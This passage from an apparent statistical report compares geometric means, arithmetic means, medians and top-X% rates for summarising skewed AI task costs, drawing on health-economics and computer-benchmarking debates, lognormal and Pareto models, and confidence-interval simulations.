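A sample of that size will also usually contain none of the one-in-630,000 tasks that contribute half the average squared cost. The sample standard deviation will then tend to be too small, and the confidence interval too narrow. The figure of 89,000 is best read as "far more than for the other statistics".

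### Whole numbers and the added 1

The logarithms of whole numbers cannot follow a smooth bell curve. In the discretised distribution with μ = 1 and σ = 1, about 58% of the values are 1, 2 or 3, and their logarithms are 0, 0.69 and 1.10. The distribution also leaves out the part of the lognormal curve below 0.5, which holds 4.5% of the probability. The average logarithm therefore no longer equals μ, and it rises by only about 0.08 when μ rises by 0.1.

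The loss affects all five statistics, but it affects the geometric mean most because that statistic drew the most information from the small values. Recalculating the ratios for the discretised distribution gives about 1.3 for the top-50% rate, 1.6 for the arithmetic mean, 2.4 for the top-10% rate and 12 for the top-1% rate. The order is the same, but the geometric mean's advantage is slightly smaller.

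Analysts add 1 to citation counts because some articles have zero citations and zero has no logarithm. They average ln(1 + x), then subtract 1 after converting back. Adding 1 hardly matters for large values. If x rises by 10% from 100, ln(1 + x) rises by 0.094, almost the same as ln(x). If x rises by 10% from 0.1, ln(1 + x) rises by only 0.009. Proportional differences between small values therefore have little influence on the result, and what counts as small depends on the unit. Adding 1 to costs in dollars would shrink the differences between tasks that cost a few cents, but measuring the costs in cents first would preserve much of them.

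Thelwall also notes that adding 1 can make the geometric mean change with σ as well as with μ. Adding 1 is unnecessary when all costs are above zero.

### Why the logarithms have to be normal

Whether the geometric mean is the most precise summary depends on the shape of the logged data. *Statistical Inference* (2016) gives the Cramér–Rao inequality, which sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. For normal data with known σ, the limit for estimating the mean is σ²/n, and the sample average attains it. The sample median's variance is π/2, or 1.57, times as large, the same ratio as for the top-50% rate. The logarithms of lognormal data are normal, so no unbiased estimate of μ has a lower variance than their average.

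When the logarithms don't follow a bell curve, another statistic can be more precise than the geometric mean. Suppose they follow a double exponential curve, which has a sharper peak than the bell curve and heavier tails on both sides. So many cases then lie near the median that a shift in the curve moves many of them across the top-50% cut-off, and the top-50% rate needs only half as many cases as the geometric mean for the same precision. The top-10% rate needs 4.5 times as many cases as the geometric mean, and the top-1% rate needs about 50 times as many.

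Or suppose that all the data, not just the tail, follow a Pareto distribution, and that one system's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. A top-X% rate has a ratio of (1 − p)/p, which is 1 for the top-50% rate, 9 for the top-10% rate and 99 for the top-1% rate. The arithmetic mean's ratio is α/(α − 2), which is 3 when the tail index α is 3 and grows without limit as α falls towards 2.

Heavier tails do not by themselves favour the top-1% rate. In both examples, the top-1% rate is less precise relative to the geometric mean than it is for lognormal data, while the top-50% rate compares more favourably.

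An evaluator who doubts that the logarithms are normal can compare all the ranks, as the Mann–Whitney test does. Erik quotes its efficiency relative to the t-test on normal data as 3/π, or about 95%. Ranks do not change when we take logarithms, so for lognormal data the test needs only about 5% more cases than the geometric mean, whatever the value of σ. (The test misfired in Thelwall's demonstration because he applied it to the yearly top-1% rates of countries of different sizes, not to the articles themselves.)

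### When σ differs between the groups

All the ratios above assume that the two groups have the same σ. A reader named Mathias challenged the equivalent assumption in a comment on Erik's post, with an example in which a cut-off appears far more powerful than an average. Both groups have normally distributed values, the first with mean 0.001 and standard deviation 1, the second with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. About 31% of the first group and 40% of the second fall below −0.5. A test of these proportions needs 443 cases per group for 80% power, while a t-test on the means needs about 39 million.

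If these values were the logarithms of two agents' task costs, the top-X% rates would separate the agents easily and the geometric means would be almost useless for this. But the rates would differ because the spreads differ. The curves are nearly symmetrical around zero, so about 31% of the first agent's tasks and 40% of the second's would also lie above +0.5. Judged by the share above +0.5, the second agent would look more expensive, although its median cost would be very slightly lower.

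Erik replied that whether such a result is spurious is partly a matter of opinion, since a treatment that changes only the spread does change the proportions. Geometric means remain comparable when σ differs, but the choice of test matters more. In simulations by Motulsky and colleagues, the ordinary t-test on logarithms kept false positives near 5% when the groups were the same size. When both σ and group size differed, Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, controlled false positives much better than the ordinary test.

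## What each statistic measures

The precision results suggest an argument for reporting the geometric mean. Each system's costs are roughly lognormal, and for lognormal data an evaluator needs the fewest cases to detect a difference in μ when using the geometric mean. The other statistics would rank the systems in the same order, so the evaluator loses nothing by reporting only the most precise one.

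Later sections test whether AI costs and harms are lognormal. But even if they are, the other statistics agree on the order only when σ is the same for both systems. With equal σ, the factor exp(σ²/2) that separates the arithmetic mean from the geometric mean is the same for both and cancels. With unequal σ, the ratio of B's arithmetic mean to A's is the ratio of their geometric means multiplied by

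exp((σ_B² − σ_A²)/2),

and this extra factor can reverse the order.

### Two systems that change places

Suppose system A's task costs have a geometric mean of $1.00 and a σ of 1, and system B's have a geometric mean of $0.80 and a σ of 1.6. B might be an agent that works cheaply on ordinary tasks but keeps retrying when it gets stuck.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean (also the median) | $1.00 | $0.80 |
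| Arithmetic mean | $1.65 | $2.88 |
| Expected cost of 10,000 tasks | $16,490 | $28,770 |
| Tasks that cost more than $10 | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Spending on tasks above $10 | $1,590 | $14,630 |
| Spending on all other tasks | $14,900 | $14,140 |

Running 10,000 tasks costs about $28,800 with B and $16,500 with A, even though B's geometric mean is 20% lower. The difference comes from tasks that cost more than $10, as the last two rows show. B's total cost for tasks at or below $10 is slightly lower than A's, but the 5.7% of its tasks above $10 cost more than all its other tasks combined.

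B's geometric mean is 20% lower than A's, but its arithmetic mean is higher whenever its σ exceeds about 1.20, so a σ of 1.6 is more than enough to reverse the order.

Top-X% rates can also rank the two systems differently depending on X. For each system, 36% of tasks cost more than about $1.45. A has more tasks above any lower cut-off, and B has more above any higher one. If the evaluator pools equal numbers of tasks from the two systems, the top-50% cut-off is below $1.45, so A looks more expensive. The top-10% cut-off is about $4.60, and B looks more expensive because 13.7% of its tasks exceed that amount, compared with 6.3% of A's.

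More data will not make the two means agree on which system is cheaper. With about 560 tasks per system, the evaluator has an 80% chance of finding that B's geometric mean is significantly lower. In the same experiment, the arithmetic means would typically differ by nearly three standard errors in the opposite direction, though this figure is rough because the average of 560 of B's costs still has a quite skewed distribution. Both differences could easily be significant, and both results would be correct, because B costs less on a typical task while A costs less in total.

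### The case for the arithmetic mean

Health economists had the same argument about treatment costs, which are also skewed, because a few patients have complications, need another operation or stay in hospital for a long time. Thompson and Barber (2000), in *How should cost data in pragmatic randomised trials be analysed?*, argue that policy depends on the total budget needed to treat everyone. The arithmetic mean is the only average that gives this total when multiplied by the number of patients, however skewed the costs are.

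Their main example is a trial of two operations for heavy menstrual bleeding. Its figures are below, with the apparent saving according to each statistic.

| | Resection of the womb lining | Hysterectomy | Apparent saving from resection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | £523 | £1,053 | 50% |
| Geometric mean | £683 | £1,100 | 38% |
| Arithmetic mean | £790 | £1,110 | 29% |

Resection costs less by all three statistics, but only the 29% saving applies to a hospital's budget. A hospital that planned for 1,000 resections at the median cost would set aside £523,000 but should expect to spend £790,000. The geometric mean exaggerates the saving because resection costs were more spread out than hysterectomy costs.

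The choice can also change the result of a significance test. In a trial of treatments for back pain, patients cost £360 on average on an exercise programme and £508 under usual care. A t-test on the raw costs gave a p-value of 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from £146 in favour of usual care to £442 in favour of exercise. The Mann–Whitney test gave a p-value of 0.02. Thompson and Barber say it would have been "extremely misleading" to rely on the Mann–Whitney result. It would have misled a payer, because the trial was too small to establish which treatment cost less in total. But the result is still evidence that the costs were distributed differently.

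Researchers often chose tests by the shape of their data without asking what the tests compared. *Analysis and interpretation of cost data in randomised controlled trials* (Barber and Thompson, 1998) reviewed 45 trials published in 1995. Only half of the papers that compared costs statistically used methods that compare arithmetic means.

Thompson and Barber also report that ordinary t-tests on raw costs are adequate in most realistic situations. That advice is harder to apply to AI costs. If the resection costs were lognormal, the ratio of their two means would imply a σ of only about 0.54. At that σ, estimating the arithmetic mean takes about 16% more cases than estimating the geometric mean, but at σ = 2.33 it takes 42 times as many. The payer still needs the arithmetic mean at the higher σ, and the next section covers the difficulty of estimating it. Briggs (2000), in *Economic evaluation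 and clinical trials*, warns that the need for greater statistical power in cost analyses poses an ethical dilemma in medicine, where every extra case is a patient. AI evaluators usually avoid this dilemma because an extra case only means paying for another run.

### Objections from the journal's readers

According to a response to Thompson and Barber in the BMJ (2000), hospital statisticians routinely set aside abnormally long or costly stays before comparing the rest. England's National Health Service published reference costs on this basis and listed the outliers' excess costs separately. This makes ordinary patients easier to compare, and a payer can still recover the total by adding the excess costs back, which would be impossible if the outliers had been deleted.

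Another reader called reliance on the arithmetic mean "clearly misleading" for highly skewed data. A trial's average predicts future spending well only if expensive cases are as common in future as they were in the trial. Expensive cases also inflate the variance, so a study can miss a real difference. The reader proposed reporting the whole distribution, with medians or geometric means for the typical cost, and a separate estimate of how common the outliers are and what they cost.

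The worry about future cases is a good one, but it gives a payer no reason to use the geometric mean, which can't be converted into a bill without further assumptions. The separate estimate of outliers is more useful. In the ten task costs at the start of this report, nine tasks averaged $1.69 and one cost $60, so the arithmetic mean is

0.9 × $1.69 + 0.1 × $60 = $7.52.

If one task in 20 cost $60 instead of one in ten, the mean would fall to about $4.60. If an evaluator reports the two parts separately, readers can use their own estimate of how common expensive tasks will be.

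The third reader compared the hospital stays of two groups with the same diagnosis, 151 patients in one and 210 in the other. The average stays differed by only 0.1 days, with a confidence interval of roughly two days either way, but a rank test gave a p-value of 0.03. The odds that a patient from the first group stayed longer than a comparable patient from the second were 1.31 to 1. A manager counting beds needs the difference in averages, while the odds compare individual patients. In the corresponding comparison of systems A and B, a random task given to B costs less than a random task given to A about 55% of the time.

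This reader also noticed that the resection patients seemed to form two groups, one of which had very low costs. Finding out what distinguished the groups might be more useful than any test on the combined data. The same applies to an agent whose expensive runs have an identifiable cause.

### The case for the geometric mean

Computer engineers also disagree about how to average test results. They often test computers on a set of programs and divide each running time by the time on a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace argued in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986) that the geometric mean is the correct way to average these ratios, because the choice of reference machine then doesn't affect the comparison.

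The arithmetic mean of the ratios depends on which computer is the reference. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) gives an example. Computer 1 runs one program in 1 second and another in 1,000 seconds, while computer 2 takes 10 seconds and 100 seconds. With computer 1 as the reference, computer 2's ratios are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so computer 2 looks about five times slower. With computer 2 as the reference, computer 1's ratios are 0.1 and 10, so computer 1 looks about five times slower. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 whichever computer is the reference.

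Smith replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". It rates the two computers as equally fast, though computer 1 needs 1,001 seconds to run both programs and computer 2 needs 110. He proposed adding up each computer's times before dividing by the reference computer's total. The ratio of two computers' totals doesn't depend on the choice of reference either, so consistency alone can't justify the geometric mean.

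He also used one of Fleming and Wallace's tables to argue against them. It lists the times of three processors on two programs, which make up 60% and 40% of the workload.

| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (60%) | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Program 2 (40%) | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

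Processor Y is the slowest by the arithmetic mean and the fastest by the geometric mean. Fleming and Wallace had used the table to show that raw times should be added before normalising, so they agreed with Smith about this case. They disagreed about whether normalised ratios are worth averaging at all.

*Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a computer-architecture textbook, examines which workloads would make computers' relative performance match their geometric means. In an example with the same 9.1-fold gap in total time, the two computers have equal geometric means but perform equally only if users run the first program 100 times as often as the second. With three or more computers, generally no workload matches the geometric means. The supplement recommends measuring a real workload and weighting each program by how often people run it.

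The arithmetic mean cost over a benchmark's tasks predicts a buyer's bill only if the benchmark resembles the work the buyer will give the agent. If the designers happened to include one enormous task, that task can arbitrarily decide the comparison between agents. The geometric mean gives a doubling of cost the same weight on every task, large or small. When two agents attempt the same tasks, the ratio of their geometric means equals the geometric mean of their task-by-task cost ratios. This ratio therefore measures the factor by which switching agents typically changes the cost of a task. That is a reasonable measure for a benchmark that isn't meant to model a workload. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, also uses the geometric mean, in a setting covered in a later section.

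In Smith's example, the arithmetic mean of a set of speeds is not the total work divided by the total time. The same problem arises when reporting tasks per dollar instead of dollars per task. The ten tasks cost $75.20 together, so the agent completed 0.13 tasks per dollar. Averaging the ten separate rates gives 2.4 tasks per dollar, 18 times the true rate, because the ten-cent task alone contributes a rate of 10. For rates like these, the harmonic mean (the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their rates) gives the correct 0.13.

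### Vogel's criticism

Vogel objects that the geometric mean, unlike the arithmetic mean, the median and the mode, often lacks a clear physical meaning. It has one when quantities multiply. If three successive upgrades multiply an agent's costs by 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the combined effect is a factor of 0.1. Three upgrades that each multiplied costs by the geometric mean, about 0.46, would have the same effect. But the costs of separate tasks add rather than multiply, so their geometric mean doesn't have this meaning.

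The geometric mean estimates the median well when data are lognormal but can mislead when they are not. In the resection group, the geometric mean was £683 and the median £523, so using the geometric mean as the cost of a typical patient would have overstated it by 31%. An evaluator who wants the median and doubts the lognormal model can report the sample median, but if the model is right, this requires about 57% more cases for the same precision.

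Vogel also criticises the sample geometric mean for its bias, which for lognormal data is the factor of exp(σ²/(2n)) given earlier. The factor arises because the geometric mean of a lognormal sample is also lognormal, with σ/√n in place of σ. With a single task, the geometric mean is the cost of that task, so its expected value is the arithmetic mean. As the sample grows, the expected value falls towards the median.

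The bias is larger for the system with the larger σ. With ten tasks each, the geometric means of A and B would average $1.05 and $0.91 over many repetitions, compared with true values of $1.00 and $0.80. With three tasks each, they would average $1.18 and $1.23, which wrongly puts B above A. Random error is a bigger problem than bias in samples this small. With ten tasks, B's geometric mean has a standard error of about 0.51 on the log scale, a factor of 1.7, while its bias is 14%.

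### What a top-X% rate measures

A top-X% rate measures how often a system produces one of the largest cases. Thompson and Barber mention a medical insurer, who might want to know the chance of an extreme cost. An AI company might want to know how often a task will exceed a customer's spending limit, or how often an incident will be too severe for its ordinary response team. The average cost doesn't show either of these, and the rate doesn't show how far beyond the limit the worst cases go.

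Research evaluators take their cut-off from a worldwide pool of articles, but AI evaluators have no equivalent pool. If they pool whichever systems they are testing, each system's rate depends on the others. Suppose a third system were added to A and B with the same number of tasks, all costing more than $100. It would fill nearly the whole top 10%, and the rates for A and B would drop almost to zero even though neither had changed.

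A fixed cut-off can show whether long requests are becoming more common. A cut-off set at the longest 10% of each month's requests cannot, because the overall rate would be 10% every month by construction. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, uses a fixed cut-off to study Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It counts the individual users who submit at least one request for a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. The share of such users rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Because this measure counts users rather than requests, it can also rise when people submit more requests and so have more chances to pass the cut-off.

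For costs, a natural fixed cut-off is a budget limit or the price of having a person do the task. For harms, it could be a number of deaths or an amount of damage. If there is no obvious figure, evaluators can use the value at a chosen percentile of a reference system's results and keep that cut-off for every later comparison. With A as the reference, the top-1% cut-off is $10.24, and 5.6% of B's tasks cost more than that. The reference system needs to be run on many tasks, because the top 1% of 100 tasks is a single task.

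Evaluators should choose the cut-off before they see the results. Otherwise they could favour B by picking a cut-off below $1.45, or A by picking one above it.

### Two medians in recent reports

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. Half of the researchers used at least that much, so the average must be at least $1,200, even if everyone else used nothing, but the median sets no upper limit on the average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers used $23,000 a day. The average, and therefore the total, depends heavily on how many people use that much. If daily use were lognormal and $23,000 marked the top 1%, the average would be about $3,800. If it marked the top 10%, the average would be about $11,400. These averages value usage at list prices, which may differ from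 what it cost OpenAI to provide.

The other figure comes from a test on a cyber range, a simulated company network that an AI model tries to hack into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 per completed run for GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model. The model succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The quickest run cost an estimated $50 (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

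Since the sixth and seventh costs average $168, the 12 runs must have cost at least $1,176 in total, or $98 each on average, but the median again sets no upper limit on either figure. If the most expensive run had cost $5,000, the median would still be $168 and the average would be at least $500.

The median is arguably the better choice for judging the threat. An attacker needs to break into a network only once, and one who stopped every attempt at $168 would succeed about half the time under the test's conditions. Those conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9 notes that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. Someone paying for a thousand such runs to test a company's defences would need the arithmetic mean.

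## Estimating the arithmetic mean and the share held by the largest cases

Someone paying for an agent needs the arithmetic mean of its task costs, even when that mean is hard to estimate. At σ = 2.33, the most expensive 1% of tasks account for half of the agent's spending. A sample of 100 tasks contains one of these on average, but 37% of such samples contain none. In those samples, the average cost per task tends to be about half the true mean.

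An evaluator can average the observed costs and try to compute a confidence interval with the stated coverage, but this can take an enormous amount of data. Fitting a lognormal curve to the costs and calculating the mean from it takes much less data, but the curve has to be accurate for costs well above the largest one observed.

### The sample mean and its interval

Many samples give a mean that is too low, while a few contain an enormous case and give one that is much too high. These errors average out, so the sample mean is unbiased. The usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works poorly here because a sample without the largest cases has both a low mean and a low standard deviation. The interval therefore tends to be narrowest when its centre is too low.

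Harrell (2025), in *Measures of Central Tendency for an Asymmetric Distribution, and Confidence Intervals*, tested 18 methods of computing a confidence interval for the mean on lognormal data with σ = 1.65. He drew 5,000 samples of 200 cases each and counted how often each method's interval lay entirely below or entirely above the true mean of 3.90. An accurate 95% interval would miss the mean 2.5% of the time on each side.

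Several of the intervals come from the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed cases, with replacement, and measures how much the sample averages vary.

| Interval | Entirely below the true mean | Entirely above it | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 14.3% | 0.1% | 3.10 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 12.5% | 0.4% | 3.03 |
| Studentised bootstrap | 11.1% | 0.2% | 3.53 |
| BCa bootstrap | 8.6% | 2.2% | 3.66 |

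The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap, which adjusts for skew, did best, but its intervals contained the true mean only 89% of the time. Resampling cannot supply large values that the original sample lacks. Harrell also tried improvised corrections, such as separate standard deviations for the values above and below the mean, but these did worse than the usual interval.

Even with 50,000 cases, the usual interval fell below the true mean 4.1% of the time and above it 1.8% of the time. The sample size needed to get even that close depends heavily on σ. At σ = 1.65, the average of 50,000 cases has a skewness of about 0.29. Reaching the same skewness would take about 2,300 cases at σ = 1.27 and about 140 million at σ = 2.33.

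Differences in σ may explain part of a disagreement among health economists. *Assessing and comparing costs* (O'Hagan and Stevens, 2003) argues that the bootstrap and the usual interval can be inefficient for skewed costs even when they are technically valid. But *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs* (Mihaylova, Briggs and colleagues, 2010) cites a later simulation study by Nixon, Wonderling and Grieve in which both methods performed well in small, skewed samples. The review recommends simple methods when each group has at least several hundred patients, and possibly thousands. That sample size is reasonable for medical costs with σ near 1.27, but it would be far too small at σ = 2.33.

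Harrell prefers to report a different statistic, the pseudomedian, which is the median of the midpoints of all pairs of cases. A BCa interval for it performed very well, missing on each side between 2.6% and 2.9% of the time. But the true pseudomedian in his example is 1.57, so a payer who multiplied it by the number of tasks would budget for only 40% of the expected bill.

### The lognormal-model estimate

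If costs are lognormal, their arithmetic mean is exp(μ + σ²/2). An evaluator can therefore estimate it as

exp(m + s²/2),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logged costs in the sample. This lets ordinary tasks provide information about expensive ones, because every task helps to determine the width of the bell curve.

To find the precision of this estimate, start with its logarithm, m + s²/2. The variance of m is σ²/n. For normal data, s² has a variance of about 2σ⁴/n and varies independently of m, so s²/2 adds σ⁴/(2n). The logarithm of the estimate therefore has a variance of about

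(σ² + σ⁴/2)/n.

A small change in a logarithm is a proportional change in the original quantity, so this is also the relative variance of the estimate (its variance divided by the square of the true mean). For the sample mean, the relative variance is (exp(σ²) − 1)/n. The table gives the number of cases each estimate needs for a standard error of 10%.

| σ | Sample mean | Model estimate | Ratio |
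|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 28 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 172 | 150 | 1.15 |
| 1.27 | 400 | 290 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 5,360 | 1,200 | 4.5 |
| 2.33 | 22,700 | 2,000 | 11 |

Using the model reduces the number of tasks needed by a factor of 11 at σ = 2.33, but at σ = 1 the reduction is so small that it hardly justifies the extra assumption.

At σ = 2.33, error in s² accounts for 73% of the model estimate's variance, through the σ⁴/2 term. This term drops out of a comparison between two agents known to have the same σ. Otherwise, the evaluator has to estimate σ for each agent and accept the extra error.

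The same two variances give an interval for the model estimate, known as Cox's interval after the statistician David Cox:

exp(m + s²/2 ± 1.96 √(s²/n + s⁴/(2(n − 1)))).

For the ten task costs at the start of this report, the model estimate is $6.89, and Cox's interval runs from $0.91 to $52. The usual interval around the sample mean of $7.52 runs from −$4 to $19. Cox's interval is wider, but it excludes negative costs and extends much further upwards, where the uncertainty is.

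Harrell did not test Cox's interval, but in theory it should do well on his data. Its coverage would be close to 95% under an approximation that allows for skewness, with about 3.6% of intervals entirely below the true mean and 1.4% entirely above. A typical interval would be about 2.8 wide, narrower than any of the bootstrap intervals in the table. These estimates depend on the data being lognormal, as Harrell's were.

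In small samples, the model estimate is too high on average. *Bayesian modelling of positively skewed data* (Gregory, 2010), a thesis on medical costs, gives an exact formula for its expected value. At σ = 2.33, the formula gives an average overestimate of 86% with 20 tasks, 11% with 100 and 1% with 1,000. At this σ, the expected value is infinite with six tasks or fewer, because the estimate grows exponentially with s² and unusually large values of s² raise the average without limit.

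Gregory also shows that the model estimate can have a larger typical error than the sample mean even when the data are lognormal. At a σ of about 1.09, this happens with fewer than 26 cases. There are corrected versions of the estimate, and one by Xiao-Hua Zhou had a lower average squared error than the sample mean at every sample size and σ he examined.

### When the costs are not lognormal

Briggs, Nixon and colleagues (2005), in *Parametric modelling of cost data*, tested the model estimate on data that did not fit the model. They simulated costs with a true mean of 1,000 from lognormal distributions and from gamma distributions, which are also skewed but have lighter upper tails. They used five sample sizes, from 20 to 2,000, and varied the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) from 0.25 to 2. They drew 10,000 samples for each setting.

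The table gives the root mean square error, which combines bias and random error, for a coefficient of variation of 2. A lognormal distribution with this coefficient has a σ of 1.27.

| Cases per sample | Lognormal data: sample mean | Lognormal data: model estimate | Gamma data: sample mean | Gamma data: model estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 450 | 419 | 440 | 2,663 |
| 50 | 288 | 250 | 284 | 1,914 |
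| 200 | 143 | 122 | 141 | 1,510 |
| 2,000 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 1,378 |

The model estimate was slightly better than the sample mean on lognormal data. On gamma data, its error was larger than the true mean, and collecting more cases barely helped because the estimate converged to the wrong number. The sample mean did equally well on both, because its error depends only on the coefficient of variation and the sample size.

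Gregory, who reprints these results, recalculated them and found much larger errors on gamma data. A simple check supports him. The logarithms of these gamma costs have a mean of 4.07 and a variance of 17.2, so in large samples the model estimate approaches exp(4.07 + 8.6), or about 317,000, while the true mean is 1,000. The published error of 1,378 is therefore far too small. His exact formulas also reverse the published ranking for lognormal data with 20 cases, where the model estimate's error should be 460 and the sample mean's 447.

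The formula fails on gamma data because of the smallest costs. About 4% of these gamma costs are below 0.01. On the log scale, they are further from the average than the largest costs are, so they greatly increase s². Because the formula assumes that the log costs are symmetric, the long lower tail raises its estimate as if there were a matching upper tail, which these data don't have.

A single tiny cost can have this effect. If the cheapest of the ten tasks had cost a tenth of a cent instead of ten cents, the agent's average cost would have fallen by one cent, to $7.51, but the model estimate would have risen from $6.89 to $44.

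Real costs gave less extreme results. Briggs and colleagues also drew samples from three large medical datasets, each with a coefficient of variation near 2. Gregory repeated this with a million samples of 20 cases from each dataset. The model estimate had a slightly smaller error than the sample mean in two datasets. In the third, which covered intravenous fluids, its error was larger, and it averaged 2,002 when the true mean was 2,693. More than two thirds of the patients in that dataset cost less than a fifth of the mean, and 13% cost more than twice the mean. A single bell curve on the log scale cannot reproduce that pattern.

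Gregory's Bayesian estimator, which assumes very large values of σ are unlikely, had the smallest root mean square error in all three datasets. But its estimates averaged 1,411 on the intravenous-fluids data, 48% below the true mean. An estimator can have a low root mean square error because it avoids occasional huge overestimates, even if it is usually too low. That suits someone who needs a single guess, but a company that used such an estimator to budget for many projects would keep running out of money, because the underestimates add up while random errors partly cancel.

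*Parametric modelling of cost data* concludes that the sample mean generally remains the best choice when the true distribution is unknown, because the lognormal estimate "can perform appallingly". Manning and Mullahy's 2001 simulations of regression models for medical costs are more favourable to logarithms. According to Mihaylova and colleagues, regressions on logged costs were more precise than the main alternative, a model fitted to raw costs, when the variance on the log scale was large or the logged data had heavy, symmetric tails. They lost this advantage for some other distribution shapes. Mullahy was more cautious in later work with Edward Norton, which recommends simpler models without transformations for researchers who want to know how a factor changes the average.

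Duan's smearing estimate, a compromise from this literature, uses logarithms without assuming that they are normally distributed. The analyst divides each case by its group's geometric mean, averages the results across all the groups, and multiplies this average by each group's geometric mean. With only one group, the result is exactly the sample mean. With two agents, the method gains precision by assuming that the distributions of their log costs have the same shape and spread. It would therefore hide the difference between systems A and B in the previous section, where the more variable system had the higher bill.

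Checking a model's fit offers limited protection because, as Conigliani and Tancredi (2005) warn in *Semi-parametric modelling for costs of health care technologies*, models that fit the data equally well can give very different answers. Gregory's calculations show how this can happen with a gamma and a lognormal distribution that both have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 2,000. In the gamma distribution, one case in 1,000 exceeds about 17,500 and one in a million exceeds about 43,000. In the lognormal, the corresponding values are about 22,500 and 186,000.

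Schmoyer, Beauchamp and colleagues make the same point with a more extreme example in *Difficulties with the lognormal model in mean estimation and testing*. If the logarithms follow a t-distribution instead of a normal one, the arithmetic mean is infinite. A t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom looks almost exactly like a normal one, and a few hundred cases would rarely be enough to tell them apart. But the tail of its density falls only as a power of x, while exp(x) grows exponentially, so the average of exp(x) is infinite. The example shows how much the model estimate depends on a part of the curve that we can't check with the sample, even though no real agent can have an infinite average cost.

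At σ = 2.33, then, the model estimate adds the most precision when a poor fit would do the most harm. It is worth reporting next to the sample mean, with Cox's interval, if the evaluator has checked for unusually cheap tasks and separate clusters. A company with a million logged tasks needs it less, because the sample mean would have a standard error of only 1.5% if costs are lognormal with σ = 2.33.

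### The sample mean under a Pareto tail

If the upper tail is Pareto with α between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite, so the error of the sample mean no longer shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

A Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 shows how fast the error in the average shrinks as the sample size n grows. The chance of exceeding x is x^(−α), so one case in n exceeds n^(1/α), and the largest of n cases is typically around that size. It adds about n^(1/α)/n, or n^(−(1 − 1/α)), to the average. Much of the error depends on whether the sample contains a few cases of this size, so the error shrinks at the same rate.

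At α = 1.5, for example, the true mean is 3. The largest of 1,000 cases is typically around 100 and adds 0.1 to the average. Halving that contribution requires 8,000 cases, the largest of which is typically around 400 and adds 0.05.

| α | Increase in data needed to halve the error | Share of the total from cases rarer than one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 times | 1% |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 10% |
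| 1.2 | 64 times | 32% |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 53% |

The last column uses the Pareto share formula from the start of this report, with P = 1/1,000. At α = 1.1, the largest 1 in 1,000 cases account for more than half of the total, and a sample of 1,000 contains only one such case on average.

A lognormal distribution with a large σ can at first look similar to a Pareto distribution. At σ = 2.33, cases rarer than one in 1,000 account for 22% of the lognormal total, but cases rarer than one in a million account for only 0.8%, compared with 28% for a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1. Collecting more data therefore eventually gives a good estimate of the lognormal mean, but it improves the estimate of the Pareto mean very slowly.

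Gregory had trouble getting simulated costs with a Pareto tail to have roughly the correct standard deviation, even though he knew what it should be. He used an α of about 2.12, for which the variance is just finite, and had to search for a random seed that gave an acceptable match over 20 million costs. An evaluator with real data can't choose a sample this way.

The bootstrap doesn't help when α is below 2, because its standard justification requires a finite variance. Without one, the coverage of an ordinary 95% bootstrap interval does not generally approach 95% as the sample grows.

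The lognormal-model estimate is too low for Pareto data, and the error grows as α falls. If the whole distribution is Pareto, the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1/α and a mean 1/α above the log of the minimum. In large samples, the model estimate therefore approaches exp(1/α + 1/(2α²)) times the minimum, while the true mean is α/(α − 1) times the minimum. The estimate is 5% too low at α = 2.12, 19% too low at α = 1.5 and 66% too low at α = 1.1.

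In a small sample, a model estimate with a small bias can be more accurate than the sample mean. In Gregory's simulation with α = 2.12 and 20 cases, the model estimate had a root mean square error of 177, compared with 453 for the sample mean, even though the model was wrong. Gregory's selection of the random numbers makes the exact figures less reliable. Accepting this bias becomes a worse choice as α falls towards 1, because the bias grows and more data does not remove it.

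Conigliani and Tancredi model the tail separately. They fit a flexible curve to most of the costs and a generalised Pareto distribution to those above a threshold, which they estimate from the data. This prevents tiny costs from distorting the upper tail, but it means that only the largest cases determine the tail's shape.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks cost more than $10, and the costs above $10 follow a Pareto tail. The true average of costs above $10 is $10 × α/(α − 1), or $30 if α is 1.5. The standard estimate of α from 50 cases has a standard error of about α/√50, or 0.21, so its 95% interval runs from about 1.08 to 1.92. The average cost of the expensive tasks could therefore be anywhere from $21 to $129. This range is wide, but it represents the uncertainty from having only 50 expensive tasks better than a narrow interval around the sample mean does.

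Trimming the largest cases would make the average much more stable, but Mihaylova and colleagues reject trimming for medical cost data because patients with very high costs are real cases.

### The share held by the largest cases

The top-X% share of the total also depends on rare, large cases, but it cannot exceed 100%, so the sample share behaves differently from the sample mean.

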